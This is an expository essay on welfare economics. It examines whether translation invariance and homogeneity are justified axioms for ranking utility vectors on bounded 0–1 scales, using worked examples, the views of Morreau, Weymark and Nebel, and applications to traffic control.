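# Translation invariance and homogeneity as axioms for comparing welfare on bounded utility scales

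## Utilities between 0 and 1, and the two axioms

Welfare economists and social choice theorists study how to judge an outcome for a whole group when its members fare differently. A standard method is to assign each person a utility, a number for how well that person fares, and then apply a rule that ranks the resulting lists of numbers from worse to better for the group. One rule adds the numbers up, another takes only the lowest, and there are infinitely many more. Economists and philosophers look for axioms, general conditions that an acceptable ranking should meet, and work out which rules meet them. Under translation invariance, adding the same constant to everyone's utility in two outcomes does not change how the outcomes rank. Under homogeneity, multiplying everyone's utility by some number multiplies the group's welfare by that number. Theorists mostly study these axioms on unbounded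 scales, and some of their results need new arguments when utilities must stay between a floor and a ceiling, such as 0 and 1.

### Lists of utilities and how to rank them

A utility vector lists everyone's utilities in one outcome, with the people always in the same order. If three people have utilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, the vector is (0.2, 0.6, 0.7). Writers differ on what the numbers measure. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, take a utility to be the goodness of a person's whole life for that person, including health, length of life, autonomy, accomplishment and good relationships as well as pleasure. On their view, it need not match the person's actual preferences, because ignorance or altruism can lead people to prefer something other than their own good. D'Aspremont and Gevers (2002), in *Social welfare functionals and interpersonal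 comparability*, leave the content more open, so the number might index life expectancy or the opportunities a person has. In either case, somebody has to choose the numbers before a rule can rank anything, and rational observers may choose differently.

A bounded scale has a fixed lowest and highest value, here 0 and 1. Such scales suit cases with an obvious worst and best outcome. In cake-division problems, for instance, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (Endriss, 2010) gives each person utility 0 for no cake and 1 for the whole cake.

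A social welfare ordering ranks utility vectors from society's standpoint. It is complete, meaning that for any two vectors, one is at least as good as the other. It is also transitive, meaning that if u is at least as good as v, and v is at least as good as w, then u is at least as good as w. The ordering depends only on utilities, a restriction economists call welfarism, so two outcomes with the same utility vector tie even if they differ in other ways.

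Welfarism follows from three assumptions about a method of social evaluation: it handles every possible assignment of utilities to outcomes, it treats two outcomes as equally good whenever each person is equally well off in both, and its ranking of two outcomes depends only on people's utilities in those two. Blackorby and colleagues prove that, when there are at least three outcomes to compare, a single ordering of utility vectors then determines all of the method's rankings. Other theorists have proved variants for restricted sets of utilities. The second assumption is the most ethically significant. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, support it with the philosopher Robert Goodin's suggestion that a better outcome should be better for at least one person, since otherwise society risks empty gestures that help nobody. Critics reply that society should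 secure opportunities for well-being and leave people responsible for what they make of them. But Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, points out that one need not be a welfarist to use such an ordering, because an outcome can be better in respect of well-being without being better all things considered.

### Two outcomes and four rules

In an example with three people, outcome A gives them utilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and outcome B gives them (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). Moving from A to B raises the first person's utility by 0.2 and lowers the second's by 0.2 and the third's by 0.1.

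The utilitarian sum ranks vectors by their unweighted total. The minimum ranks them by the utility of the worst-off person. The product, which comes from John Nash's bargaining solution, multiplies the utilities and so favors an even spread as well as a high total. In Endriss's example, (4, 4) and (2, 6) both total 8, but their products are 16 and 12. The rank-weighted sum orders people from worst off to best off and weights each utility by its rank. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, A scores 0.2/2 + 0.6/3 + 0.7/6, or about 0.417.

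| Rule | A | B | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | 1.5 | 1.4 | A |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.4 | B |
| Product | 0.084 | 0.096 | B |
| Rank-weighted sum | 0.417 | 0.433 | B |

### Conditions that most theorists start from

Under weak Pareto, an outcome is better if everyone gains, while under strong Pareto it is better if at least one person gains and nobody loses. The minimum satisfies only weak Pareto, because raising the third person in A from 0.7 to 0.9 leaves the lowest utility at 0.2. The product satisfies strong Pareto as long as everyone is above 0, but if one person is at 0, the product stays 0 however much the others gain.

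Anonymity requires impartiality, so (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.6) must tie because they differ only in who has which utility. Continuity requires a strict ranking to survive any sufficiently small change in the utilities. The standard example of a rule that violates continuity is leximin, a refinement of the minimum that compares the worst off first and, if they tie, the next worst off, and so on. Leximin ranks (0.2, 0.6) above (0.2, 0.5), but lowering the 0.2 in the first vector by any amount reverses the ranking.

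Separability requires that people whose utility is the same in both outcomes not affect how the outcomes rank, whatever their utility is. For societies of two this follows from strong Pareto, so theorists normally impose it on societies of three or more. The minimum fails it, as a scaled-down version of Endriss's example shows: (0.1, 0.7, 0.8) ties with (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), but if the first person has 0.9 in both, the minimum is 0.7 in one and 0.3 in the other. The rank-weighted sum fails too. Suppose two people have either (0.4, 0.4) or (0.3, 0.57), and a third has the same utility in both cases. If the third person has 1, the uneven pair scores higher, by 0.507 to 0.500. If the third person has 0, the even pair scores higher, by 0.200 to 0.195, because the unaffected person now occupies the heavily weighted bottom place. Whether failing separability is a fault depends on one's ethics, since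 someone who cares how people stand relative to one another will expect unaffected people to matter.

The last condition, the Pigou-Dalton principle, favours transfers from the better off to the worse off. It applies when one person loses exactly what a worse-off person gains, the gap between them narrows, and everyone else's utility is unchanged. In the strict form given by *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders satisfying consequentialist equity axioms* (2026), such a transfer makes the outcome better. Endriss uses a weak form, which requires only that the transfer not make the outcome worse. The utilitarian sum satisfies the weak form but not the strict one, since a transfer leaves the total unchanged.

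These conditions don't determine how A and B rank. Transferring 0.2 from the second person to the first turns A into (0.4, 0.4, 0.7), and taking 0.1 from the third person then gives B. The first step is an improvement by the transfer principle, but the second makes things worse by strong Pareto. Their combined effect depends on the rule.

### Shifting and scaling inside the interval

The vector u + c is the result of adding the number c to every person's utility in u, and ku is the result of multiplying every utility in u by k. On the interval from 0 to 1, the invariance axioms are as follows.

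Translation invariance requires that u is at least as good as v exactly when u + c is at least as good as v + c, for all u and v with entries between 0 and 1 and every c that keeps all entries of u + c and v + c in that range.

Scale invariance is the condition that u is at least as good as v exactly when ku is at least as good as kv, for all such u and v and every k > 0 that keeps all entries of ku and kv between 0 and 1.

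The condition that the new vectors must stay inside the interval is easy to overlook. Wilkin and Beliakov (2014), in *Weakly monotone averaging functions*, include it in their definitions for functions that average numbers from a closed interval. *Fair Influence Maximization* (2020), which applies welfare theory to the choice of influencers, places all utilities between 0 and 1. It then requires the ranking to stay the same under every change from u to au + b with a > 0, although most such changes move the vectors outside the interval.

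For A and B, the proviso allows shifts from −0.2 to 0.3 and factors up to 10/7. In a pair with one person at 0 and another at 1, no shift is possible, but any vector can still be scaled down towards 0. Translation invariance is therefore weaker on this interval than on an unbounded scale.

Adding 0.3 to everyone's utility, the largest shift that keeps A's utilities at or below 1, changes A to (0.5, 0.9, 1) and B to (0.7, 0.7, 0.9). A still ranks higher on the sum, 2.4 to 2.3. B still ranks higher on the minimum, 0.7 to 0.5, and on the rank-weighted sum, 0.733 to 0.717. But the product rule now ranks A higher, 0.450 to 0.441. Its ranking reverses at a shift of 0.2, where both products equal 0.288.

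This happens because the product depends on proportional changes. In the original vectors, a move from A to B doubles the first person's utility and cuts the second's by a third and the third's by a seventh, so the product is multiplied by 2 × 2/3 × 6/7 = 8/7, a net improvement. After the shift, the absolute gains and losses are the same, but the first person's gain from 0.5 to 0.7 is a rise of only two fifths, and the product is multiplied by 0.98, a net loss. Scaling cannot change the order, because with three people, multiplying all utilities by k multiplies both products by k³. The product is therefore scale invariant but not translation invariant, while the three alternatives here satisfy both axioms.

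A much stronger requirement is that the ranking survive individual shifts, which can add a different constant to each person's utility, the same in both outcomes. For example, adding 0.3 to the first person's utility and nothing to the other two people's turns A into (0.5, 0.6, 0.7) and B into (0.7, 0.4, 0.6). The utilitarian sum still favours A by 0.1, but the minimum, the product and the rank-weighted sum all switch from B to A. Rules that give the worst off special treatment depend on who is worse off than whom, which an individual shift can change and a common shift cannot. D'Aspremont and Gevers show that two assignments of utilities agree on every numerical difference, between people as well as between outcomes, exactly when one is a common shift of the other. Endriss calls the individual version of the axiom zero independence and the common version independence of the common zero.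 The results that single out the utilitarian sum most quickly rely on the individual version.

### A single number for welfare

Scale invariance is a property of a ranking, whereas homogeneity is a property of a numerical measure that represents the ranking. For example, halving three people's utilities cuts their product to an eighth, not a half, so the product is not homogeneous, even though the ranking it gives is scale invariant. The cube root of the product gives the same ranking and is homogeneous. Since many measures can represent the same ranking, it makes little sense to require "welfare" to be homogeneous before specifying the measure.

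The equal equivalent of a utility vector u is the level W(u) that would be exactly as good as u if everyone had it. Blackorby and colleagues, who call it representative utility, prove that continuity and weak Pareto guarantee exactly one such level, and that it lies between the lowest and highest utilities in u. Giving everyone the lowest utility cannot be better than u, and giving everyone the highest cannot be worse. As everyone's utility rises together from the lowest to the highest, continuity guarantees at least one level exactly as good as u, and weak Pareto rules out a second. The argument works on the interval from 0 to 1 as well as on the whole real line. Leximin is discontinuous, and under it uneven vectors have no equal equivalent. For example, leximin ranks (0.2, 0.6) above giving both people 0.2, but below giving both people any level above 0.2, so no equal level is exactly as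 good.

If a ranking satisfies the invariance axioms, W also satisfies them in a simple form. Let w = W(u), so that u ties with (w, ..., w).

By translation invariance u + c ties with (w + c, ..., w + c), and therefore W(u + c) = W(u) + c.

By scale invariance ku ties with (kw, ..., kw), and therefore W(ku) = kW(u).

The value w lies between the lowest and highest utilities in u, so the equal vectors stay inside the interval whenever u + c or ku does. The equation W(ku) = kW(u) is homogeneity, so homogeneity and scale invariance are equivalent for w. Wilkin and Beliakov call a function linear if it is translation invariant and homogeneous and never falls when an input rises. Their standard example is the arithmetic mean.

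The equal equivalent of the utilitarian sum is the mean, which is 0.5 for A and 0.467 for B. For the minimum and the rank-weighted sum, whose weights add up to 1, the scores in the table are already equal equivalents. For the product, the equal equivalent is the cube root, which is 0.438 for A and 0.458 for B. Adding 0.3 to everyone's utility raises the cube root by 0.328 for A and 0.303 for B, whereas translation invariance requires a rise of 0.3 in both cases. The excess is larger for A, by enough to move A above B.

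### The same lives relabelled, or better lives

"Adding 0.3 to everyone's utility" can mean changing the scale or making people better off. In the first case, the numbers change but nobody's life does, as when a laboratory switches from Celsius to kelvin and adds 273.15 to every reading. In the second, the scale stays fixed and each person becomes better off by 0.3. The formula for translation invariance is the same in both cases, and so is the arithmetic that reverses the product rule's ranking.

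Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, trace the point to a 1977 passage by the economist Amartya Sen about multiplying utilities. An unchanged ranking is a reasonable requirement if everyone's utility doubles because the unit of measurement has halved, but Sen called it "quite a restriction" if utility doubles because everyone is much better off. Morreau and Weymark give an example with two outcomes for two people, (40, 70) and (50, 50). Suppose that society prefers (40, 70) for its higher total, but gives priority to the worst off once anyone falls below a certain level of well-being. If everyone's well-being halves, the outcomes become (20, 35) and (25, 25), and society switches to the equal one. If the unit of measurement is then halved, the numbers return to (40, 70) and (50, 50), although people are no better off. A ranking that depends only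 on the numbers must again favour (40, 70), while scale invariance requires it to keep favouring the equal outcome. The policy therefore cannot meet both requirements, although it is coherent to care more for the worst off when people are doing badly.

Whether the reversal in the product rule is a defect depends on what adding 0.3 means. If it only relabels the utilities, the rule is defective because it ranks the same two sets of lives in opposite ways under different notations. If it represents a real improvement, the reversal reflects an ethical view. The first person in A is badly off at 0.2, so helping that person justifies a smaller total. At 0.5 the need is less pressing, and the total counts for more. One may reject that view, but only on ethical grounds, since nothing has gone wrong with the measurement.

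The difference between relabelling utilities and changing people's welfare is clearer on a bounded scale. Suppose that 0 stands for the worst possible life and 1 for the best. A relabelling that adds 0.3 moves these ends to 0.3 and 1.3, so the numbers no longer belong to the original scale. If 0 and 1 keep their original meanings, the people in the shifted vectors must be living better lives. Relabelling by a constant makes sense only where the ends are conventions, for instance where an analyst has rescaled another measure to run from 0 to 1 for convenience.

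## The view that the axioms record what utility numbers cannot tell us

If adding 0.3 to everyone's utility only relabels the scale, keeping the ranking unchanged looks like a matter of consistency that needs no ethical defence. Much of the theory around the two axioms grew out of this idea, which goes back to Amartya Sen's 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*. The economist Kevin Roberts discusses the book at length in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006). In 1951 Kenneth Arrow had proved that no rule can turn people's individual rankings of outcomes into a social ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, one of which is that no single person dictates the result. Sen argued that Arrow's rules used too little information. A person's ranking shows that they prefer B to A, but not how much they gain or whether somebody else is worse off. Sen therefore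 let the social ranking depend on utility numbers. But these numbers can contain too much information, since some of their features depend only on the choice of scale, and the invariance axioms are meant to filter those features out.

### Same information, same ranking

Sen (1977), in *On Weights and Measures*, described the usual conditions on social judgements as ways of excluding certain types of information. d'Aspremont and Gevers make this idea precise. An observer first decides which statements about people's utilities make sense, for example "this person gains more than that one loses". Two assignments of utilities to people and outcomes are equivalent if exactly the same such statements hold in both. Equivalent assignments must lead to the same ranking of outcomes. Otherwise the ranking would depend on a difference in notation that reflects no difference in people's lives.

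Suppose that adding c to every utility in every outcome only relabels the utilities. Two outcomes with utility vectors u and v then have the vectors u + c and v + c in the new notation, and their ranking must not change. Under welfarism, a single ordering of utility vectors ranks the outcomes in either notation, so it must rank u + c against v + c as it ranks u against v, which is translation invariance. Scale invariance follows from common scaling in the same way. The argument assumes that one ordering applies in both notations, and critics who think that no invariance follows from measurement dispute that assumption.

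On this view, an axiom reflects what the observer does not know about welfare. The fewer statements about welfare the observer accepts, the more relabellings of the utilities preserve those statements, and the ranking must stay the same under all of them.

### The ladder of relabellings

The table lists five kinds of relabelling and the statements that still hold after each. Outcome A is again (0.2, 0.6, 0.7) and outcome B is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6). The factor k is positive, and a subscript i marks numbers that may differ from person to person.

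| Permitted relabelling | Statements that keep their meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Common shift: u + c | Exact differences | The first person gains 0.2 from a move from A to B |
| Common scaling: ku | Ratios of levels | In A the second person is three times as well off as the first |
| Common shift and scaling: ku + c | Ratios of differences | In A the second person's lead over the first is twice what the first gains from the move to B |
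| Individual shifts, common unit: kuᵢ + cᵢ | Comparisons of gains, but not of levels | The first person gains twice as much as the third loses |
| Individual shifts and scalings: kᵢuᵢ + cᵢ | Comparisons of one person's own gains | If an outcome C gives the first person 0.8, that person's step from A to B is half the step from B to C |

Common shifts and common scalings are treated separately because neither includes the other. Adding 0.2 to everyone's utility reduces the second person's utility in A from three times the first person's to twice (0.8 against 0.4), but leaves the first person's gain at 0.2. Halving all utilities keeps the ratio at three but reduces the gain to 0.1.

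When both changes are harmless, neither of those statements is meaningful, and only ratios of differences remain. If two utilities differ and the new numbers multiply the gap between them by k, then keeping all ratios of differences the same requires every other gap to be multiplied by k too. Each new number is then k times the old one plus a constant that is the same for everybody, so an observer who accepts only ratios of differences must accept both axioms.

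If each person's utilities can be shifted by a different constant, the observer can no longer tell who is worse off. Gains and losses stay the same, because the constant cancels when one subtracts a person's utility in A from their utility in B. Sen needed this requirement for a utilitarian rule, and it is still in use. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026), the planner may rely on differences in utility, within and between people, but not on levels.

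The bottom row leaves less information than it seems to, because comparing the sizes of one person's gains takes at least three outcomes, while the ordering of utility vectors compares two at a time. For two outcomes, Blackorby and Bossert show that individual shifts and scalings can reproduce any change that keeps each person's order of preference. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting 0.7, for instance, turns the first person's 0.2 and 0.4 into 0.1 and 0.9. The only information left about A and B is that the first person prefers B and the other two prefer A. Arrow's theorem starts from this kind of information, so his impossibility result applies again.

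In all five rows, everyone's utility is measured on the same kind of scale. Khmelnitskaya (2002), in *Social welfare functions for different subgroup utility scales*, studied populations in which the kind of scale differs between groups, for example where only some groups' utilities are ordinal. When the groups' scales are independent of one another, a single group's utilities often determine the whole ranking.

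Perhaps an observer can judge only which of two utility differences is larger, not their ratio. With few outcomes, this is less information because, as d'Aspremont and Gevers point out, the utilities 1, 2 and 4 order all differences in the same way as 1, 2 and 5. But if utilities fill a whole interval, the observer can find small steps of equal size and count how many fit in each difference, which determines the ratios. Roberts adds that this counting uses outcomes other than the two being compared. If the observer may use only the order of utility differences between those two, the one rule that avoids a dictator adds up two people's utilities and ignores everyone else's.

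### What the filter removes

Even the third row, which economists tend to regard as rich in information, leaves out a good deal. Roberts observes that an observer who accepts only comparisons of levels and differences cannot tell a society in abject poverty from one with unlimited riches, because adding a common constant to everyone's utility turns one into the other. Nor can such an observer care more about inequality as inequality grows. In Roberts's example, scaled down here to the interval from 0 to 1, society is indifferent between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.7). Halving all four utilities and adding 0.25 gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.45, 0.6). Subtracting 0.25 from the original utilities and then doubling gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.9). Society must be indifferent within each of these pairs too. In every pair the worse-off person loses half of what the better-off person gains, and society must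 accept that rate whether the resulting gap is 0.15 or 0.6. All of these steps stay inside the interval, so bounding the utility scale does not prevent this result.

D'Aspremont and Gevers think one can reject an invariance axiom because one dislikes the rankings it leads to, since they doubt that ethical intuitions help in judging such axioms directly. They suggest, for example, that one may reject Arrow's informational basis because it leaves no room for anonymity. This fits poorly with the view that the axioms describe the limits of what we know, because disliking a conclusion does not supply the missing facts. The dislike makes better sense as a reason to look for richer comparisons.

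### Choosing a rung for traffic

Since 2025, control engineers have used the ladder to decide what the automatic systems that allocate road space, water and electricity should optimise. They work with costs instead of utilities, but the reasoning is the same. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) considers 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters who share the last part of a route, which has a fast link and a slow one. If only changes in delay are comparable between people, the planner minimises total delay, and it does not matter who gets the fast link. If levels are comparable too, on the ground that everyone has 24 hours in a day, the planner may favour the long-distance commuters to make up for their delay on the first part. A planner who thinks delays cannot be compared between people, perhaps because some chose a large house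 over a short commute, maximises the product of the commuters' reductions in delay relative to uncontrolled traffic.

The choice also affects how engineers measure inefficiency. The price of anarchy is a ratio that compares traffic when drivers pick their own routes with the best traffic a planner could arrange. If drivers lose 12 minutes each where 10 would be possible, the ratio is 1.2. If the modeller includes an access road that takes everyone 30 minutes, it falls to 42/40, or 1.05, although nobody drives differently. *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (Shilov, He and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by counting each traveller's saving relative to a reservation cost, the cost at which that traveller would give up the trip. In the paper's example with two travellers, raising the toll on a congested road from 0 to 4 raises the price of anarchy from 1.055 to 1.086 if one adds the savings, lowers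 it from 1.134 to 1.057 if one multiplies them, and leaves it at 1.143 if one looks only at the smaller saving. So whether the toll is harmful, helpful or irrelevant depends on the comparisons one allows. In the paper's model of Zurich, with 14,178 trips, the least efficient toll is about 0.00016 francs per kilometre for the sum and 0.00022 for the minimum.

Changing one person's unit can cause similar trouble. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) describes a small game in which tripling one player's payoffs does not change how anyone plays, but moves the price of anarchy from 3/2 to 13/8 if welfare is a sum. If welfare is a product, the factor of 3 cancels and the ratio stays at 9/4. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that engineers state the comparability they assume as part of a system's specification.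 That seems sensible, since so much depends on this assumption.

The label "non-comparable" is a little misleading for the product, though. A saving is the difference between two of the same person's costs, so any constant added to both drops out. Once each person has a fixed benchmark, only the unit remains arbitrary. D'Aspremont and Gevers stress that a fixed zero is itself information that can be compared between people. By multiplying savings, the engineers treat reaching the reservation cost as the same zero for every traveller.

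### When the scale has ends

The ends of a bounded scale can also serve as benchmarks if they are meaningful, and how strongly ignorance supports the two axioms depends on which ends are. In the three cases below, everyone shares one scale, and a relabelling replaces each utility x with ax + b, where a > 0.

Both ends of the scale are conventions. An analyst who converts an index of living standards to a scale from 0 to 1, by choosing a low and a high goalpost, may prefer to print the results from 0 to 100, so that A becomes (20, 60, 70). This alone proves little, because the ends move with the numbers. A rule that multiplies people's distances from the bottom of the scale ranks A and B the same way whether the scale runs from 0 to 1, from 0 to 100 or from 30 to 130.

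The analyst could have put the goalposts elsewhere. Lowering both by c adds c to every utility, and raising the top one from 1 to 1.25 multiplies every utility by 0.8. In general, any shift or scaling that keeps the numbers between 0 and 1 corresponds to a different choice of goalposts for the same lives. If the choice is arbitrary, the ranking should not depend on it, so this case justifies both translation invariance and scale invariance. The product rule fails translation invariance, because its ranking of A and B reverses if the analyst lowers both goalposts by 0.3.

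**Only the bottom of the scale has meaning.** Suppose utility measures length of life, with 0 for no life and 1 for a chosen reference lifespan. If the reference is 100 years, the people in A, who live for 20, 60 and 70 years, have utilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7. If it is 125 years, their utilities are 0.16, 0.48 and 0.56. This relabelling multiplies each utility by 0.8. No relabelling can add a constant, because zero years must stay at 0. Roberts notes more generally that a single independent norm, placed at zero, reduces the permitted relabellings to common scalings.

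This case justifies scale invariance, and with it homogeneity of the equal equivalent, but not translation invariance. Adding 0.1 to everyone's utility would mean ten more years of life for each person, which is more than a change of notation. The product rule is appropriate here because the first person's life doubles from 20 to 40 years whatever the reference lifespan. If the top has meaning and the bottom does not, the same argument supports invariance to scaling people's distances from the top, which is a different requirement from scale invariance.

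Suppose both ends of the scale have meaning, with 0 the worst possible life and 1 the best. A relabelling au + b must then send 0 to 0, so b = 0, and 1 to 1, so a = 1. Since the only possible relabelling leaves every number unchanged, ignorance of the scale supports neither translation invariance nor homogeneity.

This holds even for an observer who accepts only ratios of differences. A utility of 0.2 is such a ratio, namely the distance from the worst life to this person's life divided by the distance from the worst life to the best. In the extreme case, which Roberts calls total comparability, an independent yardstick fixes every number. With it, an observer can tell poverty from riches, and a rule may then respond more strongly to inequality among people who are badly off.

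A defender of the axioms could go further and deny that the numbers between 0 and 1 mean anything beyond their order. Relabellings then need not be linear. For example, taking the fourth root of every utility keeps 0 and 1 in place and preserves the order of all lives. An observer who accepts every increasing relabelling that fixes 0 and 1 must accept both axioms for utilities strictly between them, because for any given set of such utilities, some relabelling of this kind shifts or scales them. But this position rules out the utilitarian sum along with the product, which is more than most supporters of the axioms want. The sum favours A by 1.5 to 1.4 before we take fourth roots, but B by 2.471 to 2.464 afterwards.

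Another reply is that 0 and 1 may well have meaning, but nobody can measure where a given life falls between them. Roberts distinguishes comparisons that are meaningless from comparisons that have an answer we don't know. Invariance is a natural response only to the first kind. Suppose that the true utilities in A and B are the listed ones plus some unknown c between −0.2 and 0.3, the same for everyone, and that the product is the right rule. Then B is better if c is below 0.2, and A is better if c is above it. A cautious observer would decline to rank the two. A bolder one would estimate, and if every value of c in that range is equally likely, the expected product is higher for B by about 0.008. Translation invariance would instead require the ranking to be the same whatever the value of c, and not knowing c is no reason to believe that it is.

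## The view that utilities are quantities and no invariance follows

The argument from relabelling to invariance assumes that the same ordering of utility vectors ranks outcomes whatever scale is used. Morreau and Weymark reject this assumption, as does the philosopher Jacob Nebel on slightly different grounds. If they are right, the arbitrariness of utility scales supports neither translation invariance nor homogeneity, and anyone who wants those axioms has to defend them as ethical claims.

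### Where the argument for invariance goes wrong

Suppose an analyst halves the unit of measurement, so that the utility vectors u and v become 2u and 2v. Nobody's life has changed, so 2u and 2v on the new scale must rank as u and v did on the old one. The argument then assumes that only the numbers count, so 2u and 2v must rank the same way on the old scale. But on the old scale, 2u and 2v describe people who are twice as well off. The argument therefore implies that society's ranking of the outcomes cannot change when everyone's life becomes twice as good, which is a much stronger requirement than that the ranking not depend on the unit of measurement.

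Morreau and Weymark agree that a change of unit must not affect the ranking, but deny that outcomes with the same utility numbers must be ranked the same way on different scales. Economists get that claim from the conditions behind welfarism, one of which requires two outcomes to keep their ranking whenever their utility numbers stay the same. This condition is reasonable as long as the numbers keep their meaning, but their meaning can change with the scale. A utility of 1 can stand for the best possible level of well-being on a scale from 0 to 1, but for the worst after the analyst converts that scale to one from 1 to 3.

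Morreau and Weymark describe a society that favours (40, 70) over (50, 50) until people become badly off. It sets a minimum acceptable utility. If everyone reaches the minimum in both outcomes, the outcome with the higher total wins. Otherwise, the outcome with the higher lowest utility wins. Suppose utility is life expectancy in years and the minimum is 25. Then (40, 70) wins by 110 to 100. If the same numbers instead count half-years, they describe lives half as long and the minimum becomes 50. Now 40 falls below the minimum, so (50, 50) wins. Morreau and Weymark prove that on any one scale this rule is complete and transitive.

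### Making the scale an input

Their remedy is to make a method of social evaluation take both utilities and scales as inputs. A scale consists of the permitted numbers and an interpretation of what each number means, much as a marking guide sets out what earns an A. The conditions behind welfarism apply only to comparisons on one scale, and the result is one ordering of utility vectors for each scale. Invariance links these orderings. If S′ is S with its unit halved, the ordering for S′ must rank 2u and 2v as the ordering for S ranks u and v.

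The arbitrariness of the unit implies nothing more. Society can choose any sensible ordering for utilities in years, and the link then determines the ordering for half-years. Several famous results do not carry over to this framework. In 1977 d'Aspremont and Gevers showed that the utilitarian sum is the only anonymous, strongly Paretian rule if people's gains are comparable but their levels are not. With scales as inputs, the same premises require only that, when everybody uses the same scale, the ordering treat people alike and favour gains to anyone. Arrow's conclusion that there must be a dictator no longer follows either.

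In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel objects that this gives up too much. We would like a single rule that returns the same verdict whichever equivalent scale an analyst uses, but Morreau and Weymark supply a different rule for each scale. In a later paper, Nebel adds that it is unclear what would fix the meaning of a utility the way a marking guide fixes the meaning of a grade.

### Constants that carry units

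Nebel instead keeps one rule and applies it to amounts of welfare rather than bare numbers. An amount includes its unit, as in a mass of 5 kilograms. Multiplying the number 5 by 1,000 could mean rewriting 5 kilograms as 5,000 grams, which leaves the mass unchanged, or replacing the object with one of 5,000 kilograms. Including the unit distinguishes the two cases.

A rule may also refer to a particular amount, and an analyst who changes the unit must convert that amount too. For example, a rule for boiling water can specify 100 degrees Celsius or 212 degrees Fahrenheit. This doesn't imply that Celsius is the one true scale, or that water would stay in the same state if its Celsius temperature doubled.

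Nebel's other example has the form of a welfare comparison. Ann and Bob grow trees that start at 1 metre and double in height every year. Ann grows one tree for a year and another for two, so her trees average 3 metres. Bob grows both of his for a year and nine months, so his average 3.36 metres. If every tree grows for twelve times as long, Ann's average is about four times Bob's. Counting the original periods in months also multiplies every number by twelve, but the heights don't change, and Bob's trees are still taller on average. This is because the height in metres after time t is 2 to the power of t/(1 year), and someone who counts in months must write "12 months" where the formula has "1 year".

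With a threshold of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, Morreau and Weymark's rule compares two outcomes by their total utility if everyone has at least 0.3 in both, and by their lowest utility otherwise.

| Outcomes on the 0–1 scale | Winner, threshold 0.3 | Winner on 0–100, threshold 30 | Winner on 0–100, threshold left at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.7), by 1.1 to 1 | the same, by 110 to 100 | the same, by 110 to 100 |
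| (0.2, 0.35) and (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25), by 0.25 to 0.2 | the same, by 25 to 20 | the other one, by 55 to 50 |

Halving the utilities in the first pair gives the second pair and changes the winner from the unequal outcome to the equal one, so the rule violates scale invariance. But converting both the utilities and the threshold to the 0–100 scale preserves every ranking. A ranking can change only if the analyst converts the utilities but not the threshold.

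The rule also violates translation invariance. In A, which is (0.2, 0.6, 0.7), the first person is below the threshold of 0.3, so the rule compares the lowest utilities, and B, which is (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), ranks higher. If all three people become better off by 0.1, everyone reaches the threshold, and A ranks higher because its total is 1.8 and B's is 1.7. If the analyst instead moves both ends of the scale down by 0.1, the utilities are the same numbers as after the improvement, but the threshold also rises to 0.4, so B still ranks higher.

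More generally, a relabelling that replaces every utility x by ax + b also replaces the threshold 0.3 by 0.3a + b. The same people are below the threshold afterwards, and the order of the totals and of the lowest utilities does not change. So the arbitrariness of the scale justifies invariance when utilities and constants change together, but the two axioms require invariance when only the utilities change.

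### Smoother rules

The threshold rule is crude because it ignores gains to better-off people while anyone is below 0.3, and a tiny drop below 0.3 can reverse a ranking. Nebel's main example, the Kolm–Pollak rule, has neither fault. It ranks outcomes by the sum of −e^(−u/λ) over all people, where u is a person's welfare and λ is a fixed positive amount of welfare. Since u and λ have the same unit, u/λ is a pure number and is the same on every scale with the same zero. The better off someone is, the less a further gain to them counts. If λ is 0.4, the weight on a small gain halves with each 0.277 increase in the person's welfare.

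With this λ, (0.2, 0.8) has an equal equivalent of 0.397, so the rule ranks it slightly below 0.4 for both people. If everyone's welfare halves, homogeneity requires the equal equivalent to fall to 0.198, but it falls only to 0.223, so the rule now ranks the unequal outcome (0.1, 0.4) above 0.2 for both. The Kolm–Pollak rule does satisfy translation invariance, even though it contains the constant λ, because adding the same amount to everyone's utility multiplies every term of the sum by the same factor.

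Constants also appear in population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed level from each person's utility before adding up. If the level is 0.05, adding someone with a utility of 0.01 to a population of one person at 0.1 makes things worse. If both utilities are multiplied by ten, the newcomer has 0.1 and the addition makes things better.

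Norihito Sakamoto (2021), in *Can Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings Show Compassion for Both Relative Inequality and Poverty?*, examines which rules Morreau and Weymark's approach admits. The paper starts with an example about money. If a dollar is worth 100 yen, society should rank ($1, $5, $10) against ($2, $3, $5) as it ranks (¥100, ¥500, ¥1,000) against (¥200, ¥300, ¥500). It has no such reason to rank ($100, $500, $1,000) against ($200, $300, $500) in the same way, because those people are a hundred times richer.

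Sakamoto therefore applies every axiom only to vectors on one scale. Anonymity, strong Pareto, continuity and a weaker form of separability then characterise a large family of rules. Under this weaker form, people who have the same utility and the same position in both outcomes do not affect how the outcomes are ranked. Each rule sorts people from worst off to best off, applies a continuous, increasing function to each utility, and adds the results. The function can differ between positions, which allows concern for inequality, and can be steeper at low utilities, which allows concern for poverty. If the rules must also be invariant to common shifts and scalings in the old sense, the functions have to be straight lines, so only rank-weighted sums remain.

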